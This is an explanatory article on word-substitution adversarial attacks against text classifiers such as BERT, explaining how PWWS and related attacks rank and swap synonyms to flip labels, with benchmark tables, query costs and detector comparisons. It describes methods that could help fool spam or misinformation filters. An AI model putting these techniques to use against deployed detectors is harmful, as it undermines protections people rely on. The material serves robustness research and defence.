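# Why word-substitution attacks on text classifiers differ in strength

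## What a word-substitution attack does and how its strength is measured

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or world, sports, business and technology for news items. A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. A human reader should still give the original answer, since otherwise the new label would not be a mistake. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for such attacks, gives a short example. A sentiment classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% probability.

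Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, treat word-substitution attacks as a security problem because spam filters and fake-news detectors are also classifiers. How serious the problem is depends on the attack. When Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) benchmarked attacks against BERT in *Searching for a Search Method*, the weakest combination of attack and dataset changed the label of 17% of the texts and the strongest changed nearly 97%. Researchers have offered three explanations for such differences: the substitutes are words that rarely appeared in the classifier's training data, some attacks have more synonyms to choose from, and some texts are already close to the point where the label changes.

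### From a text to a label

A classifier reads the text and computes a score for each class, called a logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a class is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability as the label, which is also the class with the highest logit.

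The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. With two classes, the margin m alone determines the top class's probability, which is 1/(1 + e^−m), so a margin of zero gives 50%. The decision boundary is the set of texts for which two classes tie for the highest score. An attack must move a text across this boundary to change its predicted label.

*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) gives the logits for a hostile film review containing the phrases "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The logit was 3.44 for the negative class and −3.46 for the positive class, a margin of 6.89 before rounding, which gives the negative class a probability of about 99.9%. An attack then replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly". The logits changed to −1.85 and 2.17, so the victim classifier (the model under attack) now classified the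 review as positive, with a margin of 4.02 and a probability of about 98%. Together, the two substitutions shifted the difference between the logits by almost 11.

Margins are more useful than probabilities here because probabilities bunch up near 100%. An attack must shift the margin by 2.3 logits more to flip a text classified at 99.99% than one at 99.9%, though the two probabilities look almost the same.

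### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues describe every attack as a combination of four interchangeable parts: a goal, a source of candidate substitutes (which they call a "transformation"), a set of constraints and a search method.

An attack's goal defines success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. With two classes, these goals are the same. The goal also provides a score for incomplete attempts, which the search uses to check whether a swap helped. The usual score is one minus the probability of the true class. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) also tried the difference between the log-probabilities of the true class and the most probable other class, which is the margin, and found that the choice of score made no difference to the results.

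To use either score, an attacker must be able to read the classifier's probabilities. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) calls this grey-box access, and distinguishes it from white-box access to the whole model and black-box access to only the predicted label. Usage varies, however, and Ren and colleagues call their attack black-box although it uses probabilities throughout.

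Candidate substitutes are the words an attack may use to replace a given word. They can come from WordNet, a lexical database that lists synonyms, or from HowNet, which describes words by small units of meaning. Other attacks take the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space, where each word is a vector and similar words lie close together, or use a language model to predict words that fit in its place. These sources differ a good deal in what counts as a synonym, and some offer far more words than others.

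Constraints rule out candidates that would spoil the text. A constraint may require that the substitute keep the same part of speech, that the altered text score above some threshold of similarity to the original, or that no more than a given share of the words change. All the attacks in the TextAttack library leave stop words such as "the" unchanged. Stricter thresholds can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) reports that the same search method, used against BERT on short film reviews, succeeded 91.1% of the time under the original constraints of an attack called TextFooler and 10.6% under tighter ones. Together, the candidates and the constraints determine the search space, which is the set of altered texts the attack may produce.

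Search is the order in which an attack tries substitutions. Testing every combination is impractical for all but the shortest texts, so attacks test only some of them. A greedy search makes the most damaging single swap it can find, then looks for the next. A variant that needs less computation ranks the words by importance once, at the start, and works down the list. Beam search keeps several of the best partial attempts at each step, while genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation keep a population of altered texts and recombine them.

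Ren and colleagues introduced PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), an untargeted attack that draws its candidate words from WordNet. In the TextAttack version, the only constraint is a ban on replacing stop words, and the search ranks the words before replacing any. TextFooler is also untargeted and also ranks the words, but it draws its candidates from an embedding space and checks word similarity, part of speech and the similarity of whole sentences. If one attack beats the other on some dataset, we can't tell from the result alone which of these differences was responsible. Yoo and colleagues make this complaint about much of the literature, because papers that present a new search method often also change the search space.

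### Four measures, and how each misleads alone

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose label the attack changes. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) define after-attack accuracy as the classifier's accuracy on the test set once every correctly classified text has been attacked, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

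Calculating an attack's success rate from the classifier's accuracy after the attack also requires its accuracy before the attack. In experiments by Mozes and colleagues, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, correctly classified 94.9% of the sentences in SST-2 (a collection of sentences from film reviews), and PWWS reduced that to 57.4%. The drop is 37.5 percentage points. The success rate, as usually defined, is that drop as a share of the texts RoBERTa originally classified correctly, which is 39.5%.

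Some papers use a different denominator. The formula in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) counts the same successes but divides by all texts in the test set, including those the classifier already got wrong. This would make little difference for RoBERTa, lowering its 39.5% to 37.5%. But if a classifier is right on only 60% of its texts, an attack that flips all of its correct predictions would score 100% by the usual definition and 60% by this one.

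Neither measure shows how much an attack damages the text, so papers also report the share of words changed, often with an automatic score for similarity of meaning. Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with a simpler attack that replaces words in order of saliency, which is how much the predicted class's probability falls when an unknown-word token replaces the word. On IMDb film reviews, against a convolutional network (an older and smaller kind of classifier), the simpler attack cut accuracy from 86.55% to 9.64% and PWWS cut it to 5.50%. These accuracies are close, but the simpler attack replaced 14.38% of the words and PWWS only 3.81%. The reviews average 326 words, so that is roughly 47 replacements against 12, and a reader is much more likely to notice the simpler attack's changes. Similar ties still occur. In one comparison on Yelp reviews in *PivotAttack* (2026), two attacks both succeed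 on 12.9% of the texts, but one changes 1.6% of the words and the other 3.0%.

The remaining measure is the number of queries, or calls to the victim classifier. A real attacker may have to pay for calls or attract attention by making too many. Yoo and colleagues recorded all these quantities while holding candidates and constraints fixed. The figures below are for BERT on Yelp reviews with WordNet candidates.

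| Search method | Attack success rate | Average queries per successful attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked once by saliency | 55.3% | 232 | 9.02% |
| Greedy, all positions tried at each step | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.76% |
| Beam search, eight attempts kept | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.46% |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.67% |

The particle swarm search has the highest success rate by a clear margin, but it needs almost 20 times as many queries as the plain greedy search and changes twice the share of words, for a gain of under 12 percentage points. An attacker limited to 500 queries per text would do better with the ranked search at the top of the table, and one worried about readers noticing the changes would pick beam search. A more recent attack shows a similar trade-off. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*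 (2026) presents a genetic attack that lowers accuracy further than BAE, which takes its candidates from a language model, but the genetic attack needs just under twice as many queries and produces texts slightly less similar to the originals.

The last column can mislead because papers usually average the share of words changed over successful attacks only. An attack that succeeds just on easy texts may therefore appear to need few changes. Yoo and colleagues guarded against this by computing the column from texts that every search method flipped. *LBA* (2026), which compares attacks at fixed query budgets, excludes from its quality comparison any attack whose success rate falls more than 20% below the others.

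An attack's success rate can also be low because the attack was allowed too few attempts, not because the classifier is robust. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that this can make models look more robust than they are. They studied models that rank or grade texts, not classifiers, but stopping an attack early has the same effect on classifiers.

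### Attacks and detectors

PWWS is an attack, while FGWS, WDR and UAPAD, which appear beside it in many results tables, are detectors that decide whether an attack has altered a text. The names are easy to confuse, especially because detectors also swap, blank out or perturb parts of the text. They do this to detect an attack from how the classifier's output changes.

Each detection method looks for a different trace of an attack. FGWS, from Mozes and colleagues, looks for words that are rarer than the synonyms they may have replaced. WDR, from Mosca and colleagues, looks for single words whose removal changes the label. *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) proposes UAPAD, which looks for texts so close to the decision boundary that one small, fixed change to the input flips their label.

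Detectors are evaluated with separate measures. The false positive rate is the share of unaltered texts that a detector wrongly flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that were attacked) and recall (the share of attacked texts that were flagged).

An attack can be strong even if a detector catches it with a high F1. In tests by Mozes and colleagues on IMDb reviews, RoBERTa kept 87.3% accuracy under a baseline attack that swaps random words for random synonyms, but only 41.0% under PWWS. The detector FGWS reached an F1 of 86.6% on the random swaps and 82.3% on PWWS, so the weaker attack was, if anything, slightly easier to detect when it succeeded.

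### The three explanations in one example

Suppose a two-class classifier labels the invented five-word review "Gripping, clever, charming little thriller" positive with a margin of 3.0 logits, or a probability of about 95%. The best available substitute for "gripping" lowers the margin by 1.4, the best for "clever" by 1.0, for "charming" by 0.8 and for "little" by 0.2. "Thriller" has no synonym. For illustration, this example assumes that the effects add up. Real classifiers process words in context, so one swap may change the effect of another.

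A greedy attack replaces "gripping" first, which lowers the margin to 1.6. Replacing "clever" lowers it to 0.6, and replacing "charming" lowers it to −0.2. The label is now negative, with a probability of about 55%, so the attack stops without replacing "little".

If we remove the synonym for "gripping" and change nothing else, the three remaining substitutes shift the score by only 2.0 logits in total. This is less than the 3.0 required, so the attack fails whatever order it tries them in. One explanation for differences in attack strength is therefore the supply of synonyms, since no search method can make up for a missing substitute.

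Alternatively, if the attack keeps all its substitutes but the review starts with a margin of 1.2, which still gives the positive class a probability of 77%, replacing "gripping" is enough to flip the classification. The attack now changes one of the five words instead of three, so it would look stronger and harder to notice on the standard measures, although the attack itself is the same. The review's distance from the decision boundary explains the difference.

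The modest 55% at the end is typical of these attacks. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *ADDMU* that attacks normally stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves most attacked texts near the boundary. In an example from Mozes and colleagues, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy" and changed RoBERTa's prediction from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. The "tough trash" review, which ended at 98%, is an exception. An attack can also continue until the wrong label reaches a set confidence, and Yin and colleagues call the results far-boundary examples. This would be impossible with the invented review, because replacing "little" as well would raise the negative class to only about 60%.

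Word frequency may explain why one substitute lowers the margin by 1.4 logits and another by 0.2. If "gripping" appeared thousands of times in the training data and its substitute only twice, the classifier would have had plenty of evidence linking "gripping" to positive reviews and almost none about the substitute. The swap could then remove most of what the word contributed to the margin. Rarity would therefore make individual swaps more damaging, but it would not give "thriller" a synonym or change the review's starting margin of 3.0 logits.

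## PWWS, an attack that ranks every word before replacing any

The effect of every swap was given for the invented thriller review, but an attack on a real classifier has to find these effects by querying it. PWWS measures the effect of every available swap on the unaltered text and ranks the words by the results before replacing any.

### The algorithm step by step

PWWS starts with a text x that the classifier correctly assigns to class y. For each word, it collects the synonyms listed in WordNet. A named entity, such as a person, place or organisation, gets one extra candidate, which is the most frequent entity of the same type that never appears in texts of class y. Numbers also count as entities. In attacks on negative film reviews, the extra candidate for numbers was "7", which Ren and colleagues describe as the most frequent number in positive reviews.

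PWWS then tries each candidate alone, leaving the rest of the text as it was, and keeps the one that lowers the probability of the true class the most. The size of that fall is ΔP:

ΔPᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with word i replaced by its best substitute)

The word's saliency comes from a similar test, with an unknown-word token in place of the synonym:

Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with word i replaced by the unknown-word token)

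Saliency measures how much the classifier's output depends on a word, regardless of the word's synonyms. The idea comes from research on explaining neural networks. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In two of their three sentiment classifiers, "masterpiece" was the most important word. Some words had negative scores because the classifier did better without them. One was "bonehead" in the highly positive phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". PWWS uses the difference in probability instead, but its saliencies can be negative for the same reason.

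The score that decides the order multiplies the fall by a weight that grows with saliency:

Hᵢ = ΔPᵢ × e^(Sᵢ) / (e^(S₁) + e^(S₂) + … + e^(Sₙ))

The fraction is the softmax function applied to saliencies instead of logits, so the weights are positive and add up to one. PWWS drops words without candidates and sorts the rest by H. If every candidate for a word would raise the true class's probability, ΔP is negative and the word goes to the end of the list. PWWS then replaces the words from the top down, each with the substitute it has already chosen. It checks the label after every replacement and stops as soon as the label changes.

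### A five-word example

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Unfunny, tedious, silly, clumsy sequel" a 0.90 probability of being negative, and suppose "unfunny" has no synonyms. The review and the measurements below are invented.

| Word | Saliency S | Softmax weight | Best substitute | Fall ΔP | Score H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unfunny | 0.45 | 0.245 | none | – | – |
| tedious | 0.35 | 0.222 | boring | 0.04 | 0.009 |
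| silly | 0.20 | 0.191 | zany | 0.24 | 0.046 |
| clumsy | 0.15 | 0.182 | awkward | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| sequel | 0.02 | 0.160 | continuation | 0.03 | 0.005 |

The weight for "silly" is e^0.20 divided by the sum of all five exponentials, or 1.22/6.39 = 0.191. Multiplying this by the fall of 0.24 gives the score of 0.046.

PWWS therefore replaces "silly" first, and the classifier still labels the review negative, with a probability of 0.66. PWWS replaces "clumsy" next. If the effects of the two replacements on the margin add up, as in the thriller example, the probability of the negative class drops to about 0.33 and the label changes.

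An attack that ranked by saliency alone would replace "tedious" with "boring" before replacing "silly". This classifier links "boring" with bad reviews almost as strongly as "tedious", so the first swap lowers the probability only to 0.86. Replacing "silly" then lowers it to 0.57, and the attack needs "clumsy" as a third replacement.

"Unfunny" contributes more to the negative label than any other word, and PWWS can do nothing with it.

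### Why PWWS tests every word

A swap does a lot of damage only if the classifier's output depends on the word and the word has a synonym that the classifier scores quite differently. Whether both conditions hold depends on what the classifier learnt in training, so PWWS can't tell from the text or WordNet alone and has to test swaps on the classifier. With another classifier, replacing "tedious" with "boring" might have done a lot of damage.

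The fall influences the ranking much more than saliency does, though. Any two saliencies in the same text differ by at most 1, since each is the same starting probability minus another probability. The largest softmax weight can therefore be at most e, or about 2.7, times the smallest. The ratio between falls has no such limit, and in the example the largest fall is eight times the smallest. If one word's substitute causes three times the fall of another's, that word always ranks higher, whatever the saliencies. Saliency mostly affects the order of words whose substitutes cause similar falls.

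Saliency may not be needed, since ΔP already reflects how sensitive the position is. Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with an ordering by saliency alone but not with one by ΔP alone, so their results don't show whether saliency is needed.

Another weakness is that PWWS takes all its measurements on the unaltered text. Once "zany" is in the review, "awkward" may no longer be the best substitute for "clumsy" and may even push the score back towards the true class, but PWWS still makes the replacement.

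### How many queries the ranking takes

For a text of W words with T synonyms each, PWWS needs one query for the original text, W for the saliencies and W × T for the substitutes. Each replacement after the first takes one more query to check the label, since the result of the first is already known. An attack that replaces k words therefore makes W(T + 1) + k queries. For example, an attack that replaces two words in a five-word text with four synonyms per word makes 27 queries.

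Trying every combination would take far more queries. Yoo and colleagues give the number of possible altered texts as (T + 1)^W − 1, which is 3,124 for the same five words. For a 300-word review with five synonyms per word, the number has more than 230 digits. PWWS would need 1,812 queries to attack that review with 12 replacements.

Ranking by saliency alone takes even fewer queries, because the attack tests a word's synonyms only when it reaches that word. The total is 1 + W + kT, or 361 for the same review. A plain greedy search would take roughly 18,000, because it tests all the remaining swaps again after each replacement.

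On short texts, however, PWWS can require more queries than plain greedy search. A greedy search that succeeds with its first swap makes about W × T queries, while PWWS makes those plus the W saliency queries. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, the PWWS ordering required more queries than plain greedy search in 8 of 15 experiments, all on short texts. The table below gives the average number of queries per successful attack on BERT. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

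| Texts and source of candidates | Saliency ranking | PWWS ranking | Plain greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, WordNet | 232 | 395 | 1,480 |
| Yelp reviews, HowNet | 344 | 1,300 | 3,668 |
| SNLI sentence pairs, WordNet | 30 | 42 | 19 |

Switching from WordNet to HowNet more than triples the number of queries PWWS needs for ranking, but increases the number for saliency ranking by only about half. The formulas predict this difference when words have more candidates, because PWWS tests every candidate for every word. Yoo and colleagues doubted that PWWS's ordering was worth the extra queries.

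Later work has tried to keep the product but use fewer queries. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) replaces saliency with attention weights from a separate model, which removes the W saliency queries. It also groups similar altered versions of a text and queries one from each group instead of testing every synonym.

### The results of 2019

Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on IMDb film reviews, AG's News (news items in four categories) and Yahoo! Answers (questions and answers on ten topics). Their classifiers, all much smaller than BERT, were convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect patterns in short runs of neighbouring words, and LSTMs, which process a text one word at a time. One CNN took characters as input instead of words.

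The PWWS paper compares the attack with four simpler ones that also use WordNet. One replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes. Another estimates the effect of each synonym from the classifier's gradients, so it needs access to the model's internals. The other two choose substitutes as PWWS does, but one replaces words in the order they appear in the text and the other in order of saliency. Each attack generated 2,000 altered texts. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy before and after each attack.

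| Dataset and classifier | No attack | PWWS | Saliency order | Text order | Gradient | Random | Words replaced by PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, word CNN | 86.55% | 5.50% | 9.64% | 10.00% | 37.43% | 45.36% | 3.81% |
| IMDb, bidirectional LSTM | 84.86% | 2.00% | 3.93% | 3.57% | 14.57% | 37.79% | 3.38% |
| AG's News, character CNN | 89.70% | 56.30% | 62.45% | 58.50% | 72.14% | 67.80% | 18.93% |
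| AG's News, word CNN | 90.56% | 56.72% | 59.70% | 60.70% | 73.63% | 74.13% | 16.76% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.00% | 53.00% | 62.50% | 62.50% | 73.80% | 74.50% | 35.10% |
| Yahoo! Answers, word CNN | 96.01% | 57.71% | 66.67% | 69.15% | 80.10% | 82.09% | 25.43% |

In every row, PWWS left the lowest accuracy and replaced the smallest share of words. Of the texts that the classifier originally got right, PWWS flipped about 94% and 98% on IMDb but only 37% to 42% on the other two datasets.

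Ren and colleagues observe that the attack is less effective with more than two classes. But the datasets also differ in text length and task. Film reviews average 326 words and Yahoo! texts 108, and the classifiers label the reviews by sentiment and the other texts by topic. Ren and colleagues report an average of 279 words for AG's News, which is hard to reconcile with the AG's News examples in their paper, all under 60 words.

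The Yahoo! results are also less impressive given the share of words replaced. PWWS replaced 35% of the words, or about 38 in a 108-word text, which a reader would almost certainly notice. The other attacks replaced between 37% and 41%, so PWWS had only a small advantage. The paper's most favourable result for PWWS is on IMDb against the word CNN, where ordering by saliency changed nearly four times as many words as PWWS. Against the LSTM on the same reviews, replacing words in the order they appear changed 4.34% of them, compared with 3.38% for PWWS.

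Saliency alone was a poor guide to which words to replace first. In three of the six rows, replacing the most salient words first lowered accuracy no more than following the order of the text. This supports measuring substitutes as well, since a salient word may have no useful synonym.

The order of replacement can affect accuracy because some substitutions backfire, raising the true class's probability. An attack that makes them early may never reach the decision boundary. PWWS leaves the substitutions that backfired in its tests until last, which probably explains part of its lead. If every substitution lowered the true class's probability, a better order would mainly save replacements, since an attack that fails has replaced every word it can and should end with the same text whatever order it used.

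### What readers noticed

Ren and colleagues hired six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether people would still give altered texts their original labels. For each of three classifiers, the workers saw 100 original texts mixed with the altered version of each. They labeled every text and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a machine had modified it.

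| Texts | Classifier's accuracy | Workers' accuracy | Machine rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, word CNN: original | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.80 |
| IMDb, word CNN: altered | 22.0% | 93.0% | 2.50 |
| IMDb, bidirectional LSTM: original | 86.0% | 93.0% | 1.70 |
| IMDb, bidirectional LSTM: altered | 12.0% | 88.0% | 2.08 |
| AG's News, character CNN: original | 81.0% | 63.9% | 2.62 |
| AG's News, character CNN: altered | 69.0% | 58.0% | 2.89 |

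On film reviews the workers lost 5 percentage points of accuracy while the classifiers lost 74 or more, so most of the classifiers' new labels were mistakes. The news sample is much weaker evidence of this, because the classifier still labelled 69% of the altered texts correctly. The workers' ratings rose in all three groups. Ren and colleagues concluded that the changes are hard to perceive, but a rise from 1.80 to 2.50 suggests that the workers noticed something.

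A larger study of word-based attacks found that the changes were easier to notice. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) surveyed 378 people on more than 3,000 texts, some original and others altered by one of nine attacks. The participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. This figure combines all nine attacks, so it doesn't measure how noticeable PWWS's changes are on their own.

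Many of the traces come from the choice of synonyms. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) points out that WordNet's synonym sets ignore the word's context. In examples from Ren and colleagues, PWWS changed a police "chief" to a police "headman" and "My Little Pony" to "My Little Jigger" (both "pony" and "jigger" can mean a small glass for spirits). It also replaced "funny" with "laughable" in a favourable review, which changed the label from 96.72% positive to 74.78% negative. The classifier's mistake is understandable, since "laughable" is an insult in most film reviews.

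The extra candidate for named entities causes a different problem. To compare the attacks on a single review, Ren and colleagues chose one whose writer gave the film 1/10 and begged others not to watch it. The random attack replaced about 20 words. PWWS made one change, putting "7" into the rating, and the classifier went from 82.77% negative to 89.77% positive. The rest of the review is still clearly negative, but the swap changes a fact that bears directly on the label, which a synonym isn't supposed to do.

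### Transfer to other classifiers

An attacker who cannot see a classifier's probabilities could attack a similar model and hope the altered texts also fool the real target. Ren and colleagues tested this by altering IMDb reviews to fool one CNN, then giving them to three other classifiers: a CNN with an extra layer, a CNN with pretrained word vectors, and an LSTM.

The texts from PWWS transferred slightly less well than those from other attacks to two of the three classifiers. PWWS stops as soon as the first model's label changes, after replacing under 4% of the words on average, and such a small change may not be enough to fool another model. When every attack had to replace exactly 10% of the words, PWWS transferred best. However, that comparison favors PWWS because it could replace far more words than it normally needs to, while the other attacks, which normally changed 14% to 22% of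 the words against this CNN, had to stop early.

Adding up to 4,000 of the altered texts to the training data made the CNN more robust against the attacks and also improved its accuracy on unaltered reviews.

### How the TextAttack version differs

Results from the TextAttack version of PWWS aren't strictly comparable with those in the 2019 paper. TextAttack doesn't swap named entities, because doing so requires the full dataset and its true labels in advance. An attack like the one on the 1/10 rating is therefore impossible unless WordNet supplies the number. TextAttack also bans replacing stop words, a restriction the paper's algorithm doesn't have.

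TextAttack's *Word Swap by swapping synonyms in WordNet* collects candidate replacements from the synonyms for every sense of a word, without checking the part of speech. It discards synonyms longer than one word.

The ranking formula differs too. Where the paper multiplies the softmax weight by the fall ΔP, TextAttack multiplies it by the score of the altered text, which is one minus the probability of the true class. This equals ΔP plus a constant, 1 − P(y | x), that is the same for every word in the text. (The softmax weights don't change, because adding a constant to every saliency has no effect on them.)

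For a text classified at 99.9%, the constant is 0.001 and rarely matters. At 60% it is 0.4, which can reverse the order of two words. Suppose word A has a fall of 0.02, word B has a fall of 0.03, and A's weight is 1.2 times B's. If B's weight is set to 1, the paper's formula gives A a score of 1.2 × 0.02 = 0.024 and B a score of 0.03, so B ranks first. The library adds 0.4 to each fall, which gives A a score of 1.2 × 0.42 = 0.504 and B a score of 0.43, so A ranks first. Saliency therefore counts for more in the library's version when a text starts near the decision boundary.

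A newer option in TextAttack's search methods ranks only the first N words of a text, which limits the computation needed for very long texts. The attack then cannot replace any later words, however much their synonyms might affect the classifier's output.

Yoo and colleagues ran their benchmark in the same library, and the pseudocode they give for it also departs from the original after the ranking. It chooses each substitute again using the partly altered text, whereas the 2019 algorithm keeps the one it chose at the start. This takes up to T further queries for each word replaced. In the "sequel" example, it would retest all the synonyms of "clumsy" after inserting "zany", and could choose another synonym over "awkward" if it now worked better.

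## How much depends on the supply of synonyms

PWWS sets the order in which words are replaced, but it can only use the substitutes that its synonym source and constraints allow. If each of a text's W words has T synonyms, the text has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, because each word can be replaced by any of its synonyms or left as it is, and the unaltered text is not counted. A 20-word sentence therefore has 1,048,575 altered versions with one synonym per word, about 1.1 trillion with three, and about 6.7 × 10^20 with ten.

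Some words have many synonyms and others have none. If word i has Tᵢ synonyms, a text of W words has (T₁ + 1) × (T₂ + 1) × … × (T_W + 1) − 1 possible altered versions. The total therefore depends on how the synonyms are spread across the words. Thirty synonyms shared equally among three words give 1,330 altered texts, while thirty shared equally among ten words give 1,048,575.

But a larger search space doesn't always make an attack stronger. Suppose the four replaceable words in the invented thriller review have one synonym each, which gives 15 altered texts. Adding ten weaker synonyms for "gripping" would raise the number to 95 without strengthening the attack, which would still use the synonym that lowers the margin by 1.4 logits. Adding one synonym for "thriller" instead would raise the number only to 31, but it could lower the margin further. Extra synonyms help if they make another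 word replaceable or if they lower the margin more than the best substitute a word already had.

### Where the substitutes come from

WordNet lists a separate set of synonyms for each sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". "Recommend" has the synonym "commend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. Attacks draw on synonyms from every sense, so they may try "I highly urge it".

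Such mismatches are common. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items from AG's News that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. Of the 26,600 replacements, about 20% were synonyms for the sense the original word had in the text, 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense, and about 3.8% were another form of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. Software identified the sense of each original word, so its errors affect these shares. Some of WordNet's senses are also so close that a synonym for a different sense might still fit.

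Words can share HowNet's units of meaning, called sememes, without being synonyms, so HowNet can offer substitutes that WordNet would not.

Embedding-based attacks usually start from GloVe, a set of word vectors learnt from which words occur together. Antonyms often appear in similar contexts, so their vectors can be close. Counter-fitting corrects this by moving synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. TextFooler takes a word's 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space and rejects any whose cosine similarity to the word is below 0.5. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

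BERT can also supply substitutes, because its training included predicting hidden words. An attack can hide a word and take BERT's most probable replacements, or leave the word in place and take the highest-scoring alternatives. BERT-Attack considers 48 candidates per word and BAE considers 50. The candidates usually fit the sentence, but they can change its meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good".

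To compare these sources, Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News and collected 30 candidates for each word from each source. They used WordNet to identify synonyms and antonyms. The table shows how many of the 30 candidates fell into each category on average.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
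| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word left in place | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee describe the words in the last column as mostly unrelated to the original word. That column also includes any near-synonyms that WordNet omits, so it somewhat overstates the problem.

### One benchmark, three search spaces

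Yoo and colleagues ran the same search methods in three search spaces, which drew their substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, WordNet and HowNet respectively. They attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, short film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs, and an LSTM on both sets of reviews. That makes 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and search space. Each attack ran on 1,000 texts, or 500 for the short film reviews, with no limit on queries.

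The benchmark includes a ranked search that goes through the words in random order but picks the most damaging substitute for each word it reaches. The table shows attack success rates for BERT on Yelp.

| Search method | Embedding neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% |
| Saliency order | 33.2% | 55.3% | 92.3% |
| PWWS order | 35.3% | 58.2% | 95.1% |
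| Plain greedy | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% |
| Beam search, eight attempts kept | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% |

For any one search method, the success rate is 42 to 60 percentage points higher with the strongest search space than with the weakest, whereas search methods differ by only 17 to 24 points within any one space. Random order with HowNet beats the particle swarm with embedding neighbours by 25 points.

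The order in which an attack replaces words matters much more with HowNet than with WordNet. Switching from random order to PWWS order adds 23 points with HowNet but only 4 with WordNet. A likely reason is that the benchmark limits how much the whole text may differ from the original. HowNet makes more words replaceable, so an attack in random order can use up the allowed difference on unimportant words.

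The query counts show roughly how much the supply of synonyms differs. PWWS's ranking tests every allowed substitute and saliency ranking doesn't, so the difference between their average query counts is roughly the number of allowed substitutes per text. The table below gives this estimate for BERT, followed by the success rate of plain greedy search.

| Texts | Embedding neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
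|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 72 substitutes, 39.5% | 163 substitutes, 63.2% | 956 substitutes, 93.2% |
| Short film reviews | 13 substitutes, 20.6% | 31 substitutes, 59.4% | 147 substitutes, 78.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 4 substitutes, 19.8% | 12 substitutes, 49.6% | 69 substitutes, 87.3% |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks, so each estimate comes from a somewhat different set of texts. Even so, in all three datasets, HowNet provides about five or six times as many allowed substitutes as WordNet, WordNet provides two or three times as many as the embeddings, and the success rate rises with the number of substitutes.

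The results on short texts also suggest that some attacks run out of useful substitutes. With embedding neighbours on short film reviews, beam search, the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm all succeed on exactly 21.8% of the texts. On SNLI, every method in that search space, including random order, scores between 18.3% and 20.1%. Since such different methods succeed about equally often, they could probably have flipped few other texts with those substitutes.

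### Constraints also limit the supply

The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the synonym source, because the three search spaces also have different constraints. All three require a substitute to keep the same part of speech. HowNet substitutes must also keep the text's BERTScore, a similarity measure based on BERT's word vectors, at 0.9 or higher. WordNet substitutes must instead score at least 0.9 on a measure that compares whole-text vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Embedding neighbours must meet the BERTScore limit and have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the word they replace.

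Only the embedding neighbours are checked word by word. Yoo and colleagues left out this check for WordNet and HowNet partly because some words in those databases might not have vectors. They also assumed that a curated database would supply words of similar meaning, but Chiang and Lee's count makes this doubtful for WordNet. A score of 0.9 on one measure may also be stricter than 0.9 on another.

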